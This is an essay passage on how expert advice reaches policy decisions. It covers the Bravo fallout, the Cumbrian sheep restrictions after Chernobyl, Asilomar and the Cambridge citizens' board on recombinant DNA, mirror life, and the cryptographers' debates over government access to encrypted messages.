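On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb and, according to Waldman, twice what any of the scientists had predicted. Physicists on the project had calculated a danger zone for ships to avoid. A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was fishing outside it, some 80 to 100 miles from Bikini, when ash began to fall on the deck. The crew of 23 needed six hours to haul in their gear. Within days their skin blistered and their hair began to fall out.

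The error was partly one of physics, because the scientists had overlooked a key part of the chain reaction. But some witnesses said the test went ahead despite reports of unfavourable winds, and the authorities announced it only after the boat had left port. Nobody knows how much ash would have reached the crew if the yield had matched the prediction.

Officials then reassured people about matters they knew little about. On 18 March American doctors said the men would recover within a month, and the next day the government made the danger zone eight times larger. On 31 March Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission told reporters that radioactivity would soon fall back almost to its normal level, though the commission was only beginning to study people living where background radiation is high. Kuboyama Aikichi was the first of the crew to die, on 23 September.

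### Three weeks in Cumbria

In early May 1986, a week after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of northern and western Britain. Ministers said there was no risk to health. On 13 May officials found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram (Bq/kg, radioactive decays per second in each kilogram) in lamb from the fells, the open hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The limit was 1,000. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) covers events from then until the end of the controls that followed.

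On 20 June the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for 21 days. He told Parliament that contamination levels "will diminish before the animals are marketed" (Hansard, 1986). Brynmor John, replying for the opposition, said he understood that the contamination might continue for many years.

Jopling's forecast depended on how quickly lambs excrete caesium and on whether the new grass would be clean. According to Nisbet, lambs lose half their caesium in about 12 days, so a lamb that starts at 2,000 Bq/kg and eats clean grass would be down to about 600 after 21 days, well under the limit. Government scientists expected the new grass to be clean because they thought the soil would bind the caesium.

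Suppose instead that the grass is still contaminated, and that each day's grazing adds 80 Bq/kg to the lamb. With a half-life of 12 days, the lamb loses about 5.8% of its caesium a day, so its level stops falling at about 1,385 Bq/kg, where the daily loss equals the 80 it takes in. (In general, the level settles at the daily intake multiplied by the half-life and divided by 0.693.) The lamb would still carry about 1,570 Bq/kg at the end of a three-week ban, and it would never fall below 1,000 while it stayed on that grass. Any daily intake above about 58 Bq/kg would also keep it above 1,000.

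Waldman gives about 20 days as the half-life in soil. But caesium-137 takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity, and caesium can stay in hill soil for decades, so a figure of a few weeks makes sense only for the animal. With a 20-day half-life, the same lamb would fall to about 970 after three weeks on clean grass, just under the limit, but an intake of only 50 a day would hold it near 1,440. With either half-life, the length of the ban depended on how much caesium the grass was still supplying.

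The scientists had got this wrong. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Brian Wynne's 1992 paper based on interviews with Cumbrian farmers, traces the mistake to studies of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that roots cannot take it up. The fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so plants took it up, sheep ate the plants, and the cycle repeated. *Radiocaesium*, a short account from the Macaulay Institute, a Scottish soil research centre, also says that the early predictions were inaccurate for highly organic upland soils.

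The scientists took about two years to find this out. On 3 July, according to Hansard (1986), the government lifted restrictions on part of the Cumbrian area and kept them on the rest for another three weeks while it waited for "the expected fall". On 24 July it made the ban indefinite. By February 1988 ministers had learned the lesson. When a landowners' association cited an American study of caesium in silt loam, the government replied, in Hansard (1988), that conditions there were not relevant to Britain's peaty uplands.

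The scientists were right that sheep would lose their caesium on clean pasture. From August 1986 hill farmers could sell lambs over the caesium limit if officials marked them with paint, and nobody could slaughter these lambs until they passed a later test. The price of marked sheep collapsed. Many lowland farmers bought them, kept them on clean pasture until the caesium cleared, and sold them at a large profit.

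### What the farmers told the scientists

The scientists advised hill farmers to hold on to their lambs because they expected contamination to drop soon. Some farmers who did so lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period. The scientists also suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Hill farmers have very little of this grass and ration it, and one told Wynne that it would be "reduced to a desert in days". Using it up would also have harmed the next year's lambs. Another farmer recalled an official who expected levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported fodder such as straw. The farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

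The clearest case is an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Researchers spread different amounts of it on plots of fellside, fenced sheep into each plot, and tested them at intervals against sheep on untreated land. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The researchers went ahead but later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

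The farmers could not have corrected the forecast itself, though, because keeping sheep doesn't teach people the chemistry of caesium in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about it and had warned the government, but that official advisers, who thought like physicists, ignored them. Wynne considers the question of who knew what beforehand extremely complex. If the ecologists are right, the government would have avoided the first mistake by making better use of scientists it already had, and several of the later ones by listening to farmers.

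The restricted area lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the Cumbrian coast where a reactor had burned for days in 1957 amid much official secrecy. Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from there and that Chernobyl was a cover story. Jopling told Parliament that the mixture of two caesium isotopes in the lambs was typical of Chernobyl and not of Sellafield. The mixture does help identify fresh fallout, which contains more of the isotope that decays faster. But officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium observed came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Chernobyl was therefore a major source, but the farmers were right to doubt that it was the only one. They had asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986, and it could not produce any.

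### Were the farmers experts?

Wynne's explanation is mostly about trust. He thinks people who disregard scientific advice have often understood it well enough, but judge it by what they know of the institution giving it. When he asked farmers why they doubted the evidence about isotopes, many of them talked about the secrecy over the 1957 fire. They had also seen the scientists make two confident predictions that failed, and admit no mistake. Farmers are used to adjusting to uncertainty, so the scientists' certainty made them suspicious. One complained that the officials thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Wynne concludes that the farmers felt the scientists were refusing to recognize them as specialists, and that this mattered as much as any particular fact.

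His evidence comes from later interviews with people who had lost money, so it is better evidence of why they distrusted the scientists than of exactly what each side said in 1986. The failed predictions, however, are on the public record.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept most of this story but reject the lesson people often draw from it, that the public has scientific expertise. In their view, the case shows two small groups of specialists, only one of which had formal qualifications. They therefore call the phrase "lay expertise" an oxymoron and speak instead of "experience-based experts".

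Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can hold a serious conversation with its practitioners without being able to do the work, as a sociologist who studies physicists must. The farmers had contributory expertise about hill sheep and the ecology of the fells, but they lacked interactional expertise in radiation science, so they could not put their points in terms that the scientists would take seriously. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to understand the other to combine the two kinds of knowledge, and that the side that can do so is responsible for doing it. The ministry's scientists should have learned enough about sheep farming to use what the farmers told them. Failing that, an intermediary who knew both worlds could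 have spoken for the farmers.

This account also limits who counts as an expert. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers buy the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and keep the farmers on as managers. As owners, the financiers would have a right to a say in what happened to the sheep, though they would know nothing about them. A stake in a decision gives people a political claim, but a claim to shape the technical advice comes from relevant knowledge. A scientist from another specialism has no more claim to shape that advice than any other citizen, which is the non-transfer argument again.

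They add that sometimes fewer people should judge. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that anyone not convinced by this would not be convinced by anything. But engineers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the crash more damaging, and few viewers could have known that.

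Collins and Evans overstate the farmers' expertise when they credit them with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land. Nobody had measured caesium on the high fells before 1986, and farmers cannot see it, so they had no chance to learn how it behaved. Their expertise covered sheep, grass and the working year.

In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, Wynne (2008) makes a different objection. He says his main concern was always who decides which questions matter, rather than how much expertise the public has. Officials tend to treat a public dispute as a dispute about the size of a risk, so they mistake disagreement for ignorance of the science when people may be worried about something else, such as their dependence on an institution they distrust.

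The way the restrictions ended gives him some support. For years officials asked whether a sheep was over 1,000 Bq/kg. In a dialogue in 1997, farmers and other interested groups considered alternatives to the monitoring, including dosing sheep with a compound that stops the gut absorbing caesium. Participants rejected many of the alternatives, partly to protect the lamb's natural image. The dialogue improved the discussion, but the monitoring went on and the controls were not shortened. Later the Food Standards Agency asked how much radiation people actually received from eating the lamb. Its survey put the average for the most exposed consumers below 0.09 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. After a workshop with farmers and the meat trade and a public consultation, the agency's board agreed to lift the last restrictions on 1 June 2012, 26 years after the three-week ban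 began. International guidance prompted the change of question, but farmers had also kept asking how long the controls would last.

### Waldman's three lessons, and software

Waldman draws three lessons for technology policy from the two cases:

- Expert advice never reaches a decision untouched, because advisers, officials and politicians filter it on the way.
- Problems that involve technology need several kinds of expertise, so a government that favours one kind will make skewed policy.
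- People, animals and weather behave in ways that nobody can fully reduce to numbers, so governments should lean towards precaution.

Advice about software can lose its qualifications before it reaches decision-makers, just as advice about fallout did. In 1986 Parliament heard an unconditional promise, although the forecast behind it depended on the type of soil. A councillor might likewise hear only that the station cameras are "99.9% accurate".

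Governing software also requires several kinds of expertise. A test in one place may not hold elsewhere, even though every copy of a program is identical. A face-recognition system that performs well on clear photographs may do much worse in a dim station, just as a model of caesium in clay failed on peat. Station staff would know about the lighting and the crowds. Collins and Evans point out that computer companies already consult their most experienced customers as experts. But knowing what it is like to use a program is different from knowing what it is like to be stopped by the police because of one. Waldman's own essay shows that lawyers also need help from physicists. Besides placing the half-life in the soil, it suggests that a lower altitude might have reduced Bravo's fallout. But Bravo exploded at the surface, where it threw up the pulverised coral that fell on the crew, and a burst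 high in the air would have dropped far less nearby.

His objection to numbers does not apply well to Cumbria. The scientists' calculation left out something measurable, the caesium that sheep were taking in from the grass. Measurement later helped repair relations. Nisbet reports that farmers helped the monitoring teams, discussed the readings with them, and came to trust a local ecology institute whose scientists spoke plainly about what they did not know.

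The advice to lean towards precaution applies most clearly at sea, where a larger danger zone would have done little harm and might have saved the crew. In Cumbria the precaution was the ban, which protected people who ate lamb but left farmers to bear much of the cost. The farmers could have planned better if the ministry had told them in June 1986 that the ban might last three weeks or many years, depending on the soil. Nobody can quickly remove caesium from peat, but a software company can often withdraw a faulty program within hours, so a small trial of software may be a cheaper precaution than a ban. The company will learn little from the trial, though, unless the people it affects can report what went wrong.

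## Gene splicing: scientists' rules at Asilomar and a citizens' panel in Cambridge

In the 1970s biologists tried to agree on precautions for gene splicing, then a new technique, before it had hurt anybody. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then asked a group of residents to judge whether the precautions were good enough. Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who had offered officials knowledge that nobody had asked for, the residents knew almost nothing about the subject when they started, but the city gave them the power to call in and question experts.

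Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. They cut the DNA with enzymes that leave matching ends, so a piece of frog DNA will stick to a piece from a bacterium. They then insert the frog piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies as it grows and divides. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, and nearly all of them carry the frog gene. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and settle in people, carrying a gene that made it resist antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer.

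### A voluntary pause

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from bacteria. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli* but held off when other scientists objected. In January 1973 he helped to organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history, quotes Francis Black of Yale telling the meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. Black thought scientists should accept some risk, even if five or ten people died. This was a value judgement, and nobody had asked the technicians and neighbours who might have been among the dead.

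In April 1974 Berg met James Watson, David Baltimore and a few other biologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). On 26 July *Science* printed the open letter that came out of the meeting, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, soon known as the Berg letter. Its signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were acting on a possible danger and had little evidence of a real one. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the moratorium, which was the first voluntary one in the history of science.

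The second and more famous Asilomar meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. The historian Christoffer Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, counts 155 participants. Most were molecular biologists, but the group also included 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. The organisers wanted to settle how the research should proceed, and hardly anyone there doubted that it should. On the last evening the lawyers warned the scientists that people they injured could sue them. The next morning a large majority approved a set of strict rules.

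The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out the method the participants had agreed on, which was to estimate the risk of each type of experiment and match the containment to it. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed little more than ordinary good practice, while work with DNA from animal viruses needed a special laboratory. Biologists could also use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and the weaker the bacteria, the less the experiment depended on walls and air filters. The participants wanted scientists to put off a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous germs.

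The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the country's biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. They also ranked the bacteria from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could pass on the added DNA outside laboratory conditions. The committee that drafted the guidelines consisted mainly of biomedical researchers. The guidelines bound only scientists who took NIH money.

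### Nine residents of Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and in February 1976 it placed a classified notice in a local newspaper inviting the public to a meeting about renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story about them. A secretary passed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Robin Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes Vellucci as a populist who had fought the university for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

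Vellucci held hearings on 23 June, the day the federal guidelines came out, and on 7 July. *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), MIT's film of the hearings, shows him telling Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room are laypeople. He also warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. But some of his questions were good and had played little part at Asilomar. He asked whether the experiments would be safer in an isolated place than in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were being built in Brookline, where the dean lived, and the dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had tried to calm people by asking "Why talk just about Cambridge?" and arguing that an escaped organism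 might threaten the whole world.

The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, a 1976 account in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned against the laboratory. The council later extended the moratorium into early 1977. It also told the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

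In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained how he chose the panel's members. Some people had advised him to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. He refused because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of biologists. The city was considering the matter only because biologists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find well-informed ones who had not already made up their minds. He was also uneasy about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. So he asked residents from different parts of the city and different walks of life to serve.

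He named nine people, including the city's health commissioner, a businessman who had been mayor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked in the office of a Catholic hospital, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. None of the nine did biological research, but two were doctors (the commissioner and a specialist in infectious diseases) and one was a public health nurse. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science at Tufts University, had ties to Science for the People. The board therefore knew more about science, and was more connected to the dispute, than the phrase "citizens' panel" suggests.

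Members met twice a week for about four months and ran the board like a jury, according to *Cambridge Day* (2026), a local newspaper. They cross-examined scientists from both sides. They could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and demand reports from the biohazards committees at Harvard and MIT. Scheffler writes that they asked supporters to prove the research safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

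The citizens' panel agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead in P3 laboratories, with more precautions than the NIH required. On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council voted 9–0 to make the panel's recommendations law in the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*.

| | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, February 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH money | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
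| P4 experiments | Allowed in a P4 laboratory | Forbidden |
| P3 experiments | Some allowed with the standard strain of *E. coli* | Only with strains of EK2 or higher |
| Institution's biohazards committee | Required | Required, with a technicians' representative and an outside resident whom the city's health board had approved |
| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Laboratories also had to test their altered bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics, look for escaped organisms in their workers' intestines and report any unusual illness among staff. A new city committee could inspect the laboratories.

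### How well the board judged

The strongest evidence in the board's favour is that scientists on both sides praised it. George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said that its members had "exercised sober judgement", as Joseph Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, his account of the January meeting for the student newspaper. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. His one reservation was that requiring EK2 bacteria in P3 laboratories was strict enough for P4 experiments.

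The EK2 rule is a good test of the board because its members went beyond the federal experts on a technical matter. They took the idea from a University of Michigan study. The board's chairman, former mayor Daniel Hayes, defended the rule as an extra precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher", and said the board expected that officials might later move some P4 experiments down to P3. The safety reasoning was sound. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so a one-litre spill of an EK2 strain should leave at most about 10,000 able to pass on the added DNA, while the standard strain might leave far more.

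Hayes was wrong about the trouble. Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that the ordinance forbade work he wanted to do that was "legal by NIH" standards, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Few suitable EK2 strains existed. The city's new health commissioner replied to such complaints that if safe organisms didn't exist, biologists had a reason to create them. The board had judged the hazard reasonably but knew less than the scientists did about how much the precaution would hinder their research.

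Some biologists feared that local rules would drive research out of the city, but the long-term record is against this social forecast. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned against Cambridge. The company chose it anyway to be close to Harvard and MIT, and because the argument there was over, while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. A 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, and Biogen helped the city write new ones. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Scheffler thinks that stable local rules helped attract them, though the universities would probably have drawn many of them under any rules.

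The feared epidemics never came. By the end of the decade, researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain does not settle in a healthy human gut and that ordinary bacteria usually outcompete engineered ones. A team at the NIH fed mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not catch the virus. Many scientists concluded that they had exaggerated the danger. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and industry went on to grow altered bacteria in vats of thousands of litres, yet nobody has linked a public health crisis to the technique, so the strict early rules probably do not explain the clean record on their own. By the time Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, the rules had loosened so much that Mark Ptashne, the biologist who had pushed for it, could do his experiments in an ordinary laboratory.

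The board was therefore too cautious, but so were the experts at Asilomar and the NIH, and none of them could have known it from the evidence available in 1976. The board's members learned enough to follow a technical dispute and reach a conclusion close to that of most specialists. Collins and Evans would say that they had gained some interactional expertise. They had four months, two doctors and a nurse among their number, the federal guidelines as a starting point, and experts on both sides to expose each other's weak points. *Cambridge Day* adds that the supporters of the research had the more polished case as well as the better data, so a board swayed by polish would have made the same decision. Citizens' assemblies, including recent ones on AI, also inform a group of residents before asking for its judgement, but few give them as much time.

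The board's clearest advantage was its independence from the research. Its members said in their report that they had never worried about universities losing grants or researchers leaving the city, because they had no stake in either. They thought that people outside the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should help to weigh such risks against the benefits. Park and Thacher (1977) similarly argued in *Dealing With Experts*, published that year in *Science for the People*, that scientists' careers influenced their view of the danger. A career interest doesn't make an estimate wrong, and the enthusiasts' view of the size of this danger turned out to be closer to the truth than the critics'. But it is a good reason not to let the same people decide alone how much danger others should accept.

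Leber argues that activists, journalists and historians, among them Krimsky, turned the episode into a legend of public participation, although the city mostly adopted the federal rules. He is right that the board changed little about how biologists worked. The legal change was larger, because the federal rules applied as a condition of grants while the city's applied to everyone. Dozens of towns around Boston have since passed their own rules.

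### Two verdicts on Asilomar

Berg thought Asilomar had been a great success. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that it had allowed geneticists to "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The case for his view is strong. Leading scientists in a competitive field stopped their own experiments for months because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and told the public about it. Later scientists, including AI researchers, have cited the meeting as a model.

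Critics object to the way the organisers defined the problem. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha quote both Berg and Kennedy in *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and side with Kennedy. They argue that the organisers narrowed the discussion to accidental escapes from a laboratory, the risks molecular biologists understood best, and so obliged everyone else to defer to them. The organisers explicitly left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Participants also did not discuss industrial production, patents, the effects on farmers, or the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which they left out because they felt unable to assess the risks. Nobody came from a developing country. Krimsky's 1982 history, *Genetic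 Alchemy*, similarly describes how a broad set of social questions shrank to a technical one about containment.

In *Taking responsibility* (2025), an essay in *Science* for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut argues that the meeting's legacy lies more in the habit of scientific self-regulation it established than in any particular rule. Self-regulation also suited the scientists politically. Between 1976 and 1978, Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none. In a talk at MIT in November 1974, before the meeting, Baltimore told colleagues that they were stuck between the self-interest of scientists and the public interest.

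Some of the topics left out turned out to matter more than the one on the agenda. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly went on making weapons, and its scientists used the new genetic techniques to make germs resistant to antibiotics. In the 1990s engineered crops set off boycotts and trade disputes in which farmers and consumers raised many of the questions the organisers had set aside. Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that these disputes reopened what Asilomar had closed. This is a fair description, but it doesn't show that a longer agenda in 1975 would have prevented the disputes. The 150 biologists barely had time in four days to agree on laboratory rules, and discussing weapons could not have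 stopped a secret Soviet programme.

The critics have a better case on legitimacy. The participants were competent to sort experiments by risk, but they also decided how much risk laboratory staff and neighbours should bear, which they had no more right to do than anyone else. Bringing in citizens doesn't automatically widen the discussion, though. The city government, through Sullivan, asked the Cambridge board only about public health, so its members said that the philosophical questions about genetic engineering were beyond their charge.

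Scientists also find it hard to take back a public warning. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, told *Cambridge Day* that many residents took the biologists' pause as an admission of guilt. In 1981 Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, and a local politician asked its scientists how they expected residents to feel if the technique had frightened scientists like them only five years earlier. The company gave up on the site.

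### Mirror life

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. Social scientists and ethicists played a larger part than in 1975, and the organisers included biological weapons in the programme this time. Participants also discussed mirror life, a danger in their own field that biologists had recently begun to warn about.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Cells build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror cell would reverse all of them. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which interest drug researchers because the body's enzymes, which fit ordinary proteins, break them down slowly. Immune systems might likewise fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses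 that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this danger in *Science* and argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that they would be safe. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers in other countries then took up the issue. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who abandoned her own project. The complaint that scientists make rules to protect their own research is weaker against people who are asking funders to stop paying for work they had wanted to do.

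The 38 went further than Berg and his colleagues, who had asked for a pause and then found conditions under which work could resume. They rejected that solution for mirror bacteria because they did not trust sealed laboratories or weakened strains to contain an organism that might have no natural enemies. People make mistakes, and somebody could remove the weakness on purpose. The 38 could also act earlier, because biologists were already splicing genes in 1974, while nobody can yet build a mirror cell. A ban would therefore disrupt little current laboratory work.

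By 2026 scientists broadly agreed that mirror life should not be created, but not on how to prevent it. The synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that pretty much everyone thinks creating it is "a very, very bad idea". Tom Ireland (2026), whose article takes those words as its title, reports that prevention is proving difficult, partly because mirror molecules could lead to better medicines. The hardest case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. Drug researchers would like one because it could make long mirror-image proteins cheaply, but it would also be one of the most important parts of a mirror cell. Ed Cara (2026) writes in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict such research. Others think a ban on the ribosome would give up real treatments to avoid a distant danger.

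In November 2026 the research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, which estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. The guide is for officials who may first encounter the idea in a briefing or research proposal, and it describes the policy discussions as still emerging. Governments therefore have more time than Cambridge's council had in the summer of 1976, but so far most of what they know about the danger comes from the scientists who are asking for limits.

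## Cryptographers and government access to encrypted messages

The biologists at Asilomar were guessing at a danger that nobody had measured. Cryptographers, who design secret codes and try to break them, have had much better evidence on whether the police can have a way into private messages that nobody else can use. Governments have asked this question since the 1990s, and for thirty years most cryptographers have answered no. Their knowledge bears on it far more directly than physics bore on whether Japan would surrender, but many of them have also told governments how to fight crime and how much privacy people should have.

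Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can unscramble it. A key of 128 binary digits has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, so nobody can find it by guessing. With ordinary email, the company holds the keys, and a court can order it to hand over people's messages. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the sender's and recipient's phones have the keys. The company carries scrambled text that it cannot read, so it cannot give a court the contents of the messages.

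Officials who ask for "exceptional access" want companies to build in a way for the authorities to read encrypted messages when the law allows it. In one design, Alice's phone makes a new key for each message to Bob, scrambles the message with it, and locks a copy of the key so that only Bob's phone can open it. The phone also locks a second copy that only the government can open. Police with a warrant intercept the message, unlock the second copy of the key and use it to read the message. But phones make this second copy for every message, so a thief who stole the government's master key could read any message the thief had intercepted.

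Whether such an opening creates a risk for people the police are not investigating is a technical question. How many crimes will go undetected without it is a social forecast, and how much privacy people should give up to catch more criminals is a question of values.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had designed it to encrypt telephone calls. The chip's key had 80 binary digits, against 56 in the government's existing standard, which made the key about 17 million times harder to guess. The government would keep each chip's key in two halves, one at the Treasury and one at the national standards institute. Police with a court order could collect both halves and listen to the calls. Nobody had to buy the chip, but officials hoped government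 purchases would make it the standard.

Cryptographers objected that the NSA kept the cipher secret, so outsiders could not check it, and that a store of everybody's keys would attract spies and thieves. They also said that criminals would buy something else. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher in secret, and in July 1993 they reported no significant weakness. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, argued in *Wired* in 1994 that most criminals would buy whatever was in the shops, and that the government wanted to keep phones that nobody could tap from becoming standard. Neither side had much evidence about what criminals would buy.

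More than three dozen experts wrote to President Clinton in January 1994 asking him to withdraw the plan. They predicted that it would reduce privacy, slow innovation and make the government less accountable. Their fears were reasonable, but their skill in cryptography gave them little help in forecasting how institutions and markets would behave. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let people use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. The flaw was embarrassing evidence that even the NSA could get an access system wrong, though it hurt the police rather than the people making the calls.

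Few people bought Clipper phones, and by 1996 the scheme had effectively failed. That year a committee of the National Research Council published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Its sixteen members included cryptographers, a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Pielke prefers this sort of mixed panel to a single honest broker. Most members received secret briefings, and the committee reported that the public could debate the matter sensibly without the classified information. It concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, but accepted that it would make some investigations harder.

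The chip's best-known academic defender was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and one of the five experts who had examined the cipher. She feared that encryption that gave courts no access would shield organised crime and terrorists. In 1997 she and William Baugh, a former FBI official, published a survey of criminal cases involving encryption. In most of the investigations they heard about, the police had obtained the key, guessed a password or found other evidence. Denning had checked the prediction behind her own position, which few people on either side did.

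### "Keys Under Doormats"

In September 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that left it unable to unlock them for the police. The FBI's director, James Comey, warned the next month that investigators were "going dark", and asked companies to design their products so that they could obey court orders. In July 2015 fifteen cryptographers and security engineers replied in *Keys Under Doormats*, a report from MIT. Several of them had written a similar report about key storage in 1997.

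"Keys Under Doormats" makes three technical arguments against giving governments exceptional access to encrypted messages. First, many messaging apps delete each key after using it, so that a thief who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep a way of recovering the old keys. Second, it would make systems more complicated, and engineers find it hard enough to make simple ones secure. Third, whoever held the access keys would become a target for foreign intelligence services. The paper also points out that if an app's developer is in one country and its users are in a hundred others, somebody must decide which governments get access, including whether to give it to governments that jail their critics.

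The best evidence came from telephone networks, where many countries already required companies to build in a way to tap calls. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the tapping software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 American officials reported a larger case, in which Chinese government hackers had broken into several US telephone companies and copied information that the police had requested under court orders. Officials then advised Americans worried about their calls and texts to use encrypted apps. These cases show that spies look for lawful access systems and sometimes get in. They don't show how often thieves would steal a well-guarded master key, and Apple and Google have long protected the secret keys they use to approve software updates.

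The fifteen authors argued mostly as engineers, though Phillip Rogaway published his essay on cryptographers' political duties the same year. They said they did not object to lawful surveillance, and they asked officials to describe exactly what access they wanted so that others could test the proposal. But they also wrote that since the 1990s the police had found new and more effective ways to obtain far more data. This was a claim about police work, and skill in cryptography does not make anyone an authority on that, though two of the authors, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, had written a book on the politics of wiretapping.

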